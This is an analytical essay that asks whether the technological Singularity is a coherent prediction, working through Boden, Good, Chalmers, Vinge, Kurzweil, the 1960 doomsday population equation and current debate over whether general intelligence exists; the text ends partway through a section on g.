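# Whether the technological Singularity is a coherent prediction, and whether it presupposes general human-level AI

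## What the Singularity prediction says and how it is disputed

The technological Singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and transforms history. Most versions of the prediction include an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one and machine intelligence quickly rises far above the human level. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea between the 1950s and the 1990s, and for a long time most academics ignored it. People still dispute whether and when the Singularity will happen, and whether the idea is clear enough to count as a prediction.

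Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, thought it was nonsense. She used that word in June 2016 in Oxford University Press' *On the Singularity, emotions, and computer consciousness*, a set of answers on the publisher's blog. But she also conceded a good deal in those answers. Pulled apart, they come to four claims:

1. AI could in principle equal human intelligence. There is "nothing magical about the mind/brain", which works on scientific principles that a computer could conceivably simulate.
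2. If AI could equal human intelligence, it could probably surpass it too.
3. In practice AI probably won't equal it, because the project is too difficult and too expensive.
4. Talk of the Singularity presupposes general human intelligence in a machine, and nobody in 2016 was anywhere near simulating that.

So Boden accepted the step from equalling to surpassing, which one might expect a sceptic to dispute. She also worked within the field. Born in 1936, she trained in medicine, philosophy and psychology, and came to the University of Sussex in 1965. The university's *Obituary* (2025) records that she became founding Dean of its School of Cognitive and Computing Studies. She died in July 2025, aged 88, and the university's *Margaret Boden Annual Lecture in Interdisciplinary AI* now commemorates her.

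Boden took a similar position elsewhere. In *Professor Margaret Boden's talk at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risks*, Chace reported that she told a Cambridge audience that human-level AI was feasible in principle, but that anyone expecting it within a century would be disappointed. She went further in an interview with Bealing (2018), *It is "sheer fantasy" to think AI will ever match an intelligent human*, saying she would not be surprised if no AI system ever became more intelligent than a human across the board. The "sheer fantasy" in the title refers to a machine that could converse richly and subtly with an educated person about human concerns.

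Boden's complaint that the prediction is "nonsense" is better read as saying that believers had no grounds for their confidence than literally, as saying that the prediction has no clear content. Her reasons concern difficulty, money and missing theory, and nobody can judge a project too difficult without some idea of what finishing it would involve. Her complaint is also tied to when she made it, since "nowhere near" describes the state of a field in a particular year.

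She also included a robot takeover in her definition, telling Oxford University Press that the Singularity is the point where AI surpasses us and "the robots will take over". In autumn 2018 she told the British Academy Review that she doubted a takeover because robots won't be intelligent enough, and because they won't want to take over, since they don't want anything. Only the first reason counts against an intelligence explosion, because a machine with no wants of its own could still out-design every human engineer if people set it to the task.

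### Narrow and general

Boden's fourth claim depends on the meaning of "general". Narrow AI handles one kind of task. She described the AI of 2016 as a lot of separate, very narrow computer intelligences, many of them far better than an unaided human at their own speciality. General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many different kinds of task. The AI pioneers of the 1950s and 1960s wanted to build one integrated system with general intelligence, whose vision, language, learning, creativity and motor control would all work on many sorts of problem and cooperate when necessary. By her account, most researchers had given up on that goal.

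Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI at least as capable as a person across the range of intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more intelligent than the most intelligent human.

By 2016, machines had already surpassed people at many single tasks, and no Singularity had followed. Anyone who predicts one must therefore mean that machines will surpass people either at all tasks or at some task with unusual consequences. The obvious candidate is designing AI, because it could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves AI systems and the improved systems do the next round of improving. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI, described this as a positive feedback loop that starts with a machine better than humans at AI design.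 Boden's objection that the Singularity presupposes general intelligence depends on whether a machine could have that one skill while lacking much of the rest of human intelligence, which she did not discuss in her short answer.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" was applied to technological progress before it was linked to intelligent machines. In *John von Neumann*, a memorial essay on his friend and fellow mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. In a sentence that did not mention intelligent machines, he wrote that these seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs could not go on as before.

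The statistician I. J. Good supplied the machines. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began from the startling claim that the survival of mankind depends on building such a machine early. His argument for an explosion takes up only a few lines, and in plain steps it runs like this:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
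2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century.

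There is a small gap between steps 3 and 4, because a machine that is better than people at design may not be able to design something better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers closed this gap in *The Singularity* (2010). If people designed the first such machine, then it is within the range of what people can design. A better designer than any person can go beyond that range, so the machine can design one more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to the next machine. The conclusion is only that each machine can design a better one, and an actual explosion also requires each machine to do so.

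Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used Ulam's word for Good's idea. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry quotes part of his January 1983 *Omni* column, where he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own and that history would then become as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) noted that von Neumann had apparently been thinking of ordinary progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity. He listed routes to it besides AI, including computer networks, close links between people and computers, and improved human biology. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

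Vinge also described what we would see if his prediction failed. If thinking machines proved impracticable, or if single neurons did far more computing than most people supposed, he expected improvements in computer hardware to level off in the early 2000s. The world would have some very powerful machines, but nothing would ever "wake up".

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the word "Singularity" with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. His case relies more on the general pace of technology than on Good's mechanism. In passages that appear in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he argued that technological change is exponential and that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the present rate. He predicted that the Singularity would come in 2045. By the time his book appeared, writers were using the word in several senses, which is the source of some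 of the disputes about it.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers took Good's mechanism as the core of the idea and laid it out so that an opponent would have to say which part was wrong. He began with three definitions, and the first departs from everyday usage:

- **AI** is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human.
- **AI+** is artificial intelligence more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
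- **AI++**, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

The argument then has three premises and a conclusion:

1. There will be AI, before long (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after (the amplification premise).
4. Therefore there will be AI++, before too long.

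The time phrases are deliberately loose. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, though Chalmers thought years would be a reasonable guess for the later steps. Good's reasoning supports the amplification premise but not the equivalence premise, because Good began with a machine already better than everybody.

Each line also includes the proviso "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to halt the research. Chalmers deliberately avoided defining a defeater as anything that prevents a Singularity, because the conclusion would then be nearly trivial. The proviso complicates Boden's point about expense. If human-level AI never arrives because nobody wants to pay for it, that looks like disinclination, which Chalmers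 counted as a defeater, so his premise still holds. If the resources don't exist, perhaps people never had the capacity, in which case the premise fails. Chalmers admitted that the distinction is blurry.

### Conditional claims and dated ones

The extension and amplification premises are conditional claims, so someone who thinks human-level AI will never exist can accept them both. The prediction of "superintelligence by 2045" depends on both premises and on human-level AI arriving in time.

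A reader can be nearly convinced by the conditionals and still think the 2045 date is very unlikely. For example, suppose a reader gives a 10% chance to human-level AI arriving early enough for that date, and a 90% chance to each of the two later steps then happening in time. The chance of superintelligence by 2045 is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 8%.

The conditional form is older than Good's paper. In 1951, the computing pioneer Alan Turing said, "If a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than we do" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). He didn't say there when this might happen, but in another statement that year he thought that machines, once they had started thinking, would not take long to outstrip our "feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

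Good made both a dated prediction and a conditional argument. The prediction failed, because the twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine, but the four steps of his argument are as strong or weak as they were in 1965. A conditional argument gives no reason to expect a Singularity unless its condition will be met, so defenders who treat the Singularity as a prediction about the world also have to argue for the equivalence premise.

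### What the critics deny

Some objections concern the concept of general intelligence itself. Chalmers acknowledged that his argument assumes that intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. Without that assumption, "more intelligent than the most intelligent human" has no meaning, and all three of his premises have the same problem. Of all the objections, this one comes closest to a charge of incoherence. In *An artificial threat?* (2016), a Physics World review of Boden's 2016 book, the reviewer, not Boden, raises it in an aside, defining the Singularity as the point where machines become more intelligent than humans, "whatever that means".

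Other critics accept the concept and deny a premise, most often the equivalence premise. Chalmers's main argument for that premise is brain emulation, which means running a simulation of a brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. The brain is a machine, he argued; people will be able to emulate that machine before long; and an emulation that behaves as a human does would count as AI. Each step has its opponents:

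- The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems in mathematics, that humans are more sophisticated than any machine.
- The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose denied that any computational machine could emulate human thought.
- The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block held that even a perfect emulation might have no mind.

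Chalmers gave two short replies. First, the argument does not require the machine to be an ordinary computer, so if the brain relies on some exotic physical process, engineers could in principle build a device that relies on it too. Second, he measured intelligence purely by behaviour, so the emulation need not have a mind. Systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world either way.

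Boden also denied the equivalence premise, though in practice and not in principle, and for a reason that none of these philosophers gave. She told Oxford University Press that people would need a complete theory of how the human mind works, in every respect, before they could build AI that truly matched us. Emulation is meant to avoid this requirement, because a person can copy a mechanism part by part without a theory of what the whole does. So she needed either to show that copying fails without the theory or to argue from difficulty and cost instead. Good partly agreed with her. He thought designers would have to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both, but that is a much weaker requirement than complete understanding. Boden conceded that AI could probably surpass us, which grants most of the extension premise but not the amplification premise, since a machine slightly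 cleverer than the cleverest human is not yet a superintelligence.

One can also accept that machines will surpass people but reject the predicted growth rate. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, distinguished two routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. On one, often called a hard takeoff, the change is fast enough to rupture history. On the other, machines improve slowly, remain fairly stable and never enter exponential cycles of self-improvement. Someone who expects the slow route rejects an intelligence explosion, and the philosopher David Thorstad has argued that the growth assumptions behind such an explosion lack support. Expecting the slow route may not contradict Chalmers, whose "soon after" leaves room for decades of gradual improvement.

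Chalmers himself was sceptical that human-level AI would arrive soon. He thought AI lacked the right algorithms more than it lacked fast hardware, and in 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. He put the probability that it would exist before 2100 at over one half. Boden would also have bet against its arrival by 2030, but the two disagreed about whether it would arrive later in the century.

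## The meanings of "Singularity" and what each predicts

People use the word "Singularity" for at least four different predictions:

1. Some quantity, such as computing speed, will reach infinity at a finite date.
2. People will come to a horizon past which they cannot predict, as Vinge argued.
3. Technological change will keep accelerating until it transforms human life, as Kurzweil argued.
4. Machines will set off an intelligence explosion, as Good argued.

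The last three match the "schools" that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on advanced AI, described in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He gave each school a modest core claim and a strong claim. He wrote that the core claims support each other but the strong claims tend to conflict, and he was annoyed that people kept mixing the schools together.

Eden, Moor and colleagues, in *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), a collection of essays for and against the idea, found acceleration and discontinuity in every account they examined. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) turned this into a three-part test. A Singularity hypothesis must specify a quantity, claim that its growth will accelerate, and claim that the growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. Several well-known versions omit one of these parts.

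### A quantity that reaches infinity

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops having a sensible value, often because it goes to infinity. Most kinds of fast growth never get there. In exponential growth, a quantity x grows in proportion to its own size:

dx/dt = kx

Here t is time and k is a positive constant. The solution is x = x₀e^(kt), where x₀ is the starting value. The value of x becomes enormous but is finite on every date, and it always takes the same time to double.

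Now suppose that x grows in proportion to the square of its size:

dx/dt = kx²

Dividing both sides by x² and integrating gives 1/x = 1/x₀ − kt, and therefore

x = 1/(1/x₀ − kt)

The denominator shrinks to zero as t approaches 1/(kx₀), so x goes to infinity at that time. This is hyperbolic growth. Its percentage growth rate is kx, which rises with x, whereas the rate for exponential growth stays at k.

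For example, suppose both curves start at x₀ = 1 with k = 0.1, so that each initially grows at 10% a year. After nine years, the exponential quantity is about 2.5 and the hyperbolic one is 10. About five weeks before the end of the tenth year, the exponential quantity is 2.7 and the hyperbolic one is 100. At ten years, the hyperbolic quantity is infinite. Any power above 1, not just the square, eventually produces an infinity, but a power only slightly above 1 takes much longer. With a power of 1.1 and the same starting values, it takes 100 years.

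The best-known application to machines is the "speed explosion", which Chalmers traced to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and a 1996 one by Yudkowsky. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that human-level AI systems take over the work. They run on the chips that they design, and the process goes like this:

1. The first doubling takes two years.
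2. The designers now think twice as fast, so they get through the next two years' worth of work in one calendar year.
3. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so on.

The total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years. Each term covers half the remaining distance to 4, so the infinite series adds up to exactly four years. After ten doublings, the machines are about a thousand times faster and a day and a half remains. After thirty, they are a billion times faster and about a tenth of a second remains.

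A faster system is not necessarily more intelligent, and Chalmers treated the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion as logically independent. He also showed how they could combine. If each generation is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent than the one before, infinitely many generations fit into the same four years, and both speed and intelligence pass every finite level.

The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption behind it is very fragile. Suppose each new generation of chips also needs one month in a factory, however fast its designers think. Then doublings can never come more often than once a month, and growth no longer reaches infinity on a finite date. It settles into an exponential, still increasing about four thousandfold a year. Any fixed delay, even one second, also prevents growth from reaching infinity.

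Physics rules out the literal infinity anyway. Chalmers accepted that relativity, quantum mechanics, or a finite supply of energy would stop the process. The computer scientist Nick Szabo argued that computation needs particles, and nobody can collect them from further away than light can travel, so the supply grows at most with the cube of time. Exponential growth eventually outpaces cubic growth, so exponential growth in computing has to end too. Szabo concluded that all such curves eventually level off into an S shape.

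Chalmers replied, in effect, that human processing is unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits, so speed and intelligence might still go far beyond the human level in a short time. This seems right about speed, but it changes the prediction. Someone who gives up the infinity has to say how far growth gets before it levels off, and the formula can't be used to work that out because it doesn't include whatever stops the growth. The path can still be tested. On the simple hyperbola above, each doubling should take half as long as the one before, so if doublings stop getting shorter, the quantity is no longer following the curve.

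### The doomsday equation

In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a hyperbolic formula in *Science* under which world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

They had a reason for choosing a hyperbola. In many species, crowding makes animals compete harder for limited food and exposes them to predators, so the growth rate falls as numbers rise. But people can communicate and act together against nature, and the three thought that a larger population might therefore grow faster. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and got

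N = 179 billion / T^0.99

where N is the number of people and T is the number of years left until doomsday, which fell at 2026.87. Since the power is so close to 1, this is almost exactly the solution of dx/dt = kx². The typical error was about 7%, and the margin on the date was five and a half years either way. They even worked out that Napoleon, with the evidence available to him, could have predicted doomsday to within 30 years.

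The table compares the formula's values with actual population, in billions. The actual figures for 1900 and 1975 are Thorstad's, and the others are rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

For early October 2026, about five weeks before doomsday, the formula gives a population of about 1.7 trillion, while the actual population is a little over 8 billion. Even with doomsday moved to the latest date within the margin of error and the other constants unchanged, the formula's result is still too high, at about 15 billion for 2020.

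For decades, though, the formula looked good. Umpleby titled a 1987 contribution to *Science* "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, noted that population was ahead of the curve even in 1994, halfway to doomsday. *End of the world in 2026?* dates the divergence to around 2000. But the growth rate showed the problem much earlier, because population stayed ahead of schedule for a quarter of a century after the acceleration had stopped. The formula implied growth of about 2.5% a year in 1987 and 14% in 2020, while the real rate peaked at just over 2% in the 1960s and has been falling since.

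Von Foerster didn't expect the population to become infinite. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he was using the equation as an illustration. The paper argued for cutting the average family to a little above two children, and average family size has since fallen a long way towards that figure.

Thorstad took the case as a warning that rapid growth often slows, and noted that forecasters now expect population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. One failed hyperbola doesn't show that every other one will fail, but it does show that two thousand years of good fit can be poor evidence about the next sixty when there is no reason to think that whatever drives the growth will last. Whether AI progress could stay hyperbolic depends on how hard further improvements are to find. The equation has no term for machines, so a prediction of infinity at a finite date does not entail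 an intelligence explosion.

### A horizon past which nobody can predict

A black hole has a singularity at its centre, where density becomes infinite, and an event horizon around it, a boundary past which nobody outside can see. Eden and colleagues thought that people had borrowed the word "singularity" mainly from black holes, but Vinge's version fits the event horizon better than the singularity itself.

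Vinge described the Singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers were the first to feel this. They could once set galactic empires millions of years ahead, but by 1993 even their most careful extrapolations ran into an "opaque wall" in the near future. Vinge himself could offer only analogies, chiefly the rise of humankind, for what would happen a month or two after the event.

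Yudkowsky's strong version goes further and holds that the future is absolutely unpredictable once superhuman minds exist. To know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, a person has to play chess at Deep Blue's level, and likewise only a superhuman mind could know what a superhuman mind would do.

In ordinary cases, someone can coherently predict that prediction will fail. For example, a woman can predict with great confidence that she won't be able to predict next week's lottery numbers. Her claim doesn't contradict itself because it is about her ability to forecast, not about the numbers.

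The claim that nothing about the world after the Singularity can be predicted contradicts Vinge's own prediction that progress will be faster there. He also wrote about possible human extinction, and about niches that human-level machines might fill in a post-human world. The chess example doesn't support the absolute claim either. A weak player can't predict Deep Blue's moves but can predict that it will win, because he knows what it was built to do. A narrower claim is that our models of society will stop working because they assume that humans are the cleverest agents in it. This version is coherent, and it is probably what Vinge needed.

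Szabo argued that a prediction horizon is nothing new. If the Singularity is a point past which we can't predict, then the stock market and most aspects of the weather are already permanent, rolling Singularities. Futurists are bad at prediction anyway. We don't call the sexual revolution a Singularity, though hardly anybody in the early 1950s foresaw how it would change life over the next two decades.

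A defender can answer that people know the rough range of outcomes for markets and weather. They can't say what a share will cost next Tuesday, but they know roughly how much prices swing, and climate scientists argue over a few degrees of warming, not thousands. Vinge claims that we would lose even the range, and wouldn't know whether there would be any people. I think this answer works for the strong claim, but Szabo is right about the loose claim that we can't predict what happens next, since that has been true for most of history.

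His word "rolling" also suggests a way to test Vinge. Weather forecasters can see about as many days ahead this month as they could last month, so their horizon moves with them, whereas Vinge's is fixed in time and gets closer. If he was right, how far ahead people can usefully forecast should shrink year by year, with twenty-year forecasts failing first, then ten-year, then five-year. If forecasts at each range stay about as good as before, both up to the arrival of superhuman machines and after it, then there was no horizon. Vinge offered a little evidence of this sort. Radical ideas had taken decades to spread when he began writing, and by 1993 the lead time seemed more like eighteen months, although he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination.

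The horizon prediction doesn't entail the others. One superhuman machine that never improved itself could make our models fail, without an intelligence explosion or a long acceleration beforehand. The horizon prediction also does poorly on Thorstad's test, because it includes a discontinuity but doesn't specify a quantity that grows.

### Accelerating change

Kurzweil's version has the opposite problem. It has plenty of growth, and the discontinuity is hard to find.

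The core claim, as Yudkowsky put it, is that people expect the future to bring about as much change as they have seen in their own lives, while technology feeds on itself and speeds up. Change is faster today than it was 500 years ago, and it was faster then than 5,000 years ago. The strong claim is that technology follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so that we can predict fairly precisely when a given invention will arrive. Eden and colleagues set out the usual argument in four steps:

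1. Technological progress has been accelerating for a long time.
2. There are good reasons to expect this to continue for at least several more decades.
3. If it does, our achievements will become so great that they radically transform our bodies, minds, societies and economies.
4. So this transformation will probably happen.

Most critics dispute the second step. The futurist Theodore Modis, for instance, argued that progress always levels off after seeming to accelerate for a time. Others accept the acceleration but doubt its importance. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson thought a transition might well come in the middle of this century, but that it would matter no more on a cosmic scale than whatever follows it.

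Writers disagree about what is accelerating. They have suggested measuring computations per second per dollar, economic output, the flow of energy through a system, and the shrinking gaps between milestones such as the first vertebrates, the first mammals and the first humans. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams proposed measuring progress by how much coal society burned, a measure few people would use today. He later used his formulas to argue that history would reach its Singularity by about 2025. If an author can choose the quantity after seeing the data, they can always find one that is accelerating, so nothing could show the claim of acceleration false. The claim becomes testable once somebody names the quantity in advance and says how fast it should grow.

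"Accelerating" growth can mean two things. Thorstad distinguished absolute growth, in which going from 1 to 2 counts the same as going from 2 to 3, from relative growth, in which going from 1 to 2 counts the same as going from 2 to 4. Exponential growth accelerates only in the absolute sense, because its percentage rate is constant.

An exponential curve has no special point. A plot from 1900 to 2000 looks flat for most of the century and shoots up near the end, but if the plot is extended to 2050, the steep part moves to the middle of the twenty-first century. The curve seems to bend near the end of whatever period is plotted, so exponential change alone can't give the Singularity a date. Kurzweil called the event a "rupture in the fabric of human history", and to get a rupture he had to add a threshold that the curve crosses, such as machines matching human intelligence. Without the threshold,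 accelerating change doesn't entail an infinity, a horizon or an intelligence explosion. For example, human engineers could keep up an exponential trend for a century without ever building a machine that designs machines.

### An intelligence explosion

Good's version doesn't require infinite intelligence or a speed explosion. Chalmers used "Singularity" in Good's sense. He set aside a "strict" sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity, and a "loose" sense, in which ever-faster change has unpredictable consequences.

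Yudkowsky compared the strong form of the explosion to a nuclear chain reaction. Technology has always come from intelligence, so a technology that raises intelligence closes a loop. The loop runs away if each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. Call that average m. One initial improvement then leads to 1 + m + m² + … improvements in all, and the size of m makes an enormous difference:

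- If m is 0.5, the series adds up to 2, and the process fizzles out.
- If m is 0.9, it adds up to 10, which is useful but still stops.
- If m is 1.1, it never stops, and the fiftieth round alone brings about 117 improvements.

A machine can therefore improve itself repeatedly without any explosion. An explosion also need not reach infinity at a finite date. If m stays at 1.1 and every round takes a year, growth is exponential. It could reach infinity at a finite date only if the rounds got shorter, as in the speed explosion.

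The prediction must also specify how fast intelligence would grow. Assuming intelligence can be measured, Thorstad calculated that it would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold at 2% a year, but twenty years if it doubled every two years. The faster rate is compatible with Chalmers's "soon after", but few people would call the slower one an explosion.

What would show it false? Somebody would have to build machines better than people at designing AI, let them work on the problem with adequate resources, and find that each generation brought smaller gains until progress stalled. Nobody can run that test before the machines exist, which makes this prediction harder to refute now than a population curve. But researchers can look for earlier signs by asking which loops have closed. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three:

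- In a software explosion, AI improves only the software, and that is enough for rapid and accelerating progress.
- In an AI-technology explosion, AI has to improve chip designs as well.
- In a full-stack explosion, AI also has to improve the production of chips.

New software takes only as long as training a new model, but new chip production requires building factories, so the full-stack version would have the longest delays. Someone could reasonably expect one version and doubt the others.

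An intelligence explosion would involve rapid growth once it began, but it doesn't require centuries of smooth acceleration beforehand. It also doesn't guarantee a horizon, because people might be able to predict what very intelligent machines would bring about if they knew the machines' goals. In their strong forms, the predictions conflict. Yudkowsky's example is someone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI to predict what 2099 will be like. That person contradicts Vinge by forecasting past the horizon, and contradicts Good because progress should speed up once machines do the designing.

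Eden and colleagues thought the lack of agreement on basic questions cast doubt on whether the notion was coherent. The doubt is fair if "the Singularity" means all of the strong claims at once. But disagreement about a word doesn't make each of its meanings incoherent, and someone who specifies a meaning can usually say what would count against it.

### The charge of faith

Yudkowsky also mocked a usage in which "Singularity" just means some unspecified huge event that nerds believe in, a sort of geek religion. Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello made a serious version of this accusation in a chapter of Eden and colleagues' volume.

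They compared the Singularity with the miracles of Christianity. Both are weighty, unobservable and far from the present in time. A person might believe in such an event because of a proof from secure premises (a rationalist reason) or good evidence (an empiricist one). They found that belief in an intelligence explosion had neither. They concluded that people who believe in the Singularity are fideists, meaning they believe on faith, but not that the Singularity won't happen.

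Their main example was Chalmers's equivalence premise. They argued that it isn't certain, because one can suppose without contradiction that human minds compute things no ordinary computer can, and that AI will always run on ordinary computers. If both were true, AI could never equal us. They also complained that they had searched believers' writings for an account of how superhuman machine intelligence would differ from human intelligence and found none.

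Vinge replied in the same volume that proof isn't much use outside mathematics, and that the ideal mixture of reasoning and experiment is rarely available for questions about future technology. Planners instead consider several scenarios and watch for symptoms and benchmarks that favour one of them. He also answered the complaint about superhuman intelligence by describing a machine that passes Turing's test, which requires it to pass for human in a demanding conversation, and is then run much faster. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity". He expected real superintelligence to involve much more, but weak superhumanity is a goal as definite as Turing's.

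I find Vinge's reply mostly convincing. People can accept an uncertain premise without taking it on faith, as they do with most beliefs about the future. Chalmers gives better-than-even odds of human-level AI by 2100, which is well short of certainty. The charge has more force against someone who is sure of the Singularity and can't say what would change their mind. Von Foerster's equation, by contrast, gave numbers for every year, so people could check it and see that it was wrong.

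## Whether general intelligence is one measurable thing

Boden concedes that if AI could equal human intelligence, it could probably surpass it. Like Chalmers's premises, this claim depends on comparing machines with people. For most of his argument, Chalmers assumed that some measure gives an intelligence value to any system.

Some parts of his argument need a more informative scale of intelligence than others. Saying that a machine surpasses a person only requires ranking the two. Saying that superintelligence is as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse requires comparing the sizes of gaps. Saying that each machine is 10% more intelligent than the last requires a scale with a true zero, as weight has. Celsius temperature has no true zero, so 20°C is warmer than 10°C but not twice as warm. A critic could likewise accept rankings of intelligence but deny that it makes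 sense to say intelligence has doubled.

Some objections to the argument also rely on comparing levels of intelligence. In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, Jesse Prinz (2013) objected that Chalmers's argument proves "both too much and too little", because the same reasoning implies that a Singularity has already happened. In Chalmers's summary, Prinz argues that we probably live in a simulation created by superintelligent beings, who will probably destroy us before we can threaten them. Chalmers replied that such beings would probably run most of their simulations unobserved, to gather statistics at the end, and would have little to fear from the people inside. Prinz's scenario requires creators far more intelligent than we are, so it makes sense only if their intelligence can be meaningfully compared with ours.

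### Whether people are general

Other critics object to the word "general". Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and our feeling of being general is "simply an illusion". He gave the example of chess, which he said we are terrible at because our brains don't have enough memory to search through the tree of possible moves.

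Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, developed this view in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They give the example of Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, who is good at chess compared with other people but far worse than ordinary computers. They think that evolution made us good at what our survival required, and that we can't see our blind spots.

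Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would mean acting intelligently in every environment that a computer could simulate. By general intelligence, Hassabis meant an architecture that could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thought that human brains and today's large AI models both come close to this. He also found it amazing that people could invent chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. But Fortune (2026) reported that he told a Davos audience in January 2026 that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AI.

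Goldfeder and colleagues answered that people have neither kind of intelligence. Even if the brain could compute anything in principle, our finite memory, time and attention limit us to a tiny fraction of the possible problems. Arithmetic supports this. Suppose a problem is a rule that gives a yes-or-no answer for every combination of 100 yes-or-no facts. There are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations, and a rule can give either answer to each. Nearly all such rules have no pattern, so the only way to know one is to memorise about 10³⁰ answers.

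People, mice and any machine that anyone will ever build can handle only a vanishing fraction of all possible problems, yet hardly anyone concludes that people and mice are equally intelligent. Hassabis's test has the opposite defect, because almost everything passes it. With unlimited time and memory, a laptop can compute whatever a supercomputer can. Chalmers made a related point in his reply to Bringsjord, who had tried to rank minds by the class of things they can compute. Mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein could all belong to the same class, so it can't be used to determine which of them is more intelligent.

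The dispute therefore doesn't change the comparison. LeCun's view also allows for machines that surpass us. Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important we do, and can also do useful things we can't.

### No free lunch

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. No method of searching for solutions does better than any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems, with each counted equally. A similar result holds for prediction.

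Suppose each day is either wet or dry, so there are eight possible sequences over three days. One forecaster always predicts that the third day will be like the second, and another always predicts the opposite. Each is right in four of the eight sequences. A third forecaster with a much cleverer rule is also right in four, because for any weather on the first two days, one sequence ends wet and one ends dry.

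The tie depended on counting all eight sequences equally, but real weather doesn't produce them equally often. If the weather stays the same from one day to the next 70% of the time, the first forecaster is right 70% of the time and the second 30%.

The usual reply to critics who use the no-free-lunch theorems against general intelligence is that the real world is not a uniform sample of possible problems. Objects persist, causes repeat, and nearby places resemble each other, so a method that uses these regularities can outperform others on a huge range of tasks. The two sides disagree less here than their tone suggests. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise somewhat in the kinds of problem it learns from, and Goldfeder and colleagues say that an algorithm outperforms others by fitting its target problems. A system that fits the regularities of the whole physical world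 would be specialised relative to all possible problems, but very general across real-world tasks.

The other argument is that a system dividing a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost nothing for each one. But this assumes that every task needs its own share. Someone who learns to read can then study law, cookery and plumbing from books without having to learn to read again. The more tasks have in common, the smaller a generalist's disadvantage against a specialist, although a chess program will probably always beat a generalist with the same computing power at chess.

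### Why g may not carry over to machines

Psychologists have an empirical reason to treat intelligence as one thing. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and a statistical method called factor analysis can sum up this tendency in a single number, g. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the standard scheme, Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which puts g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

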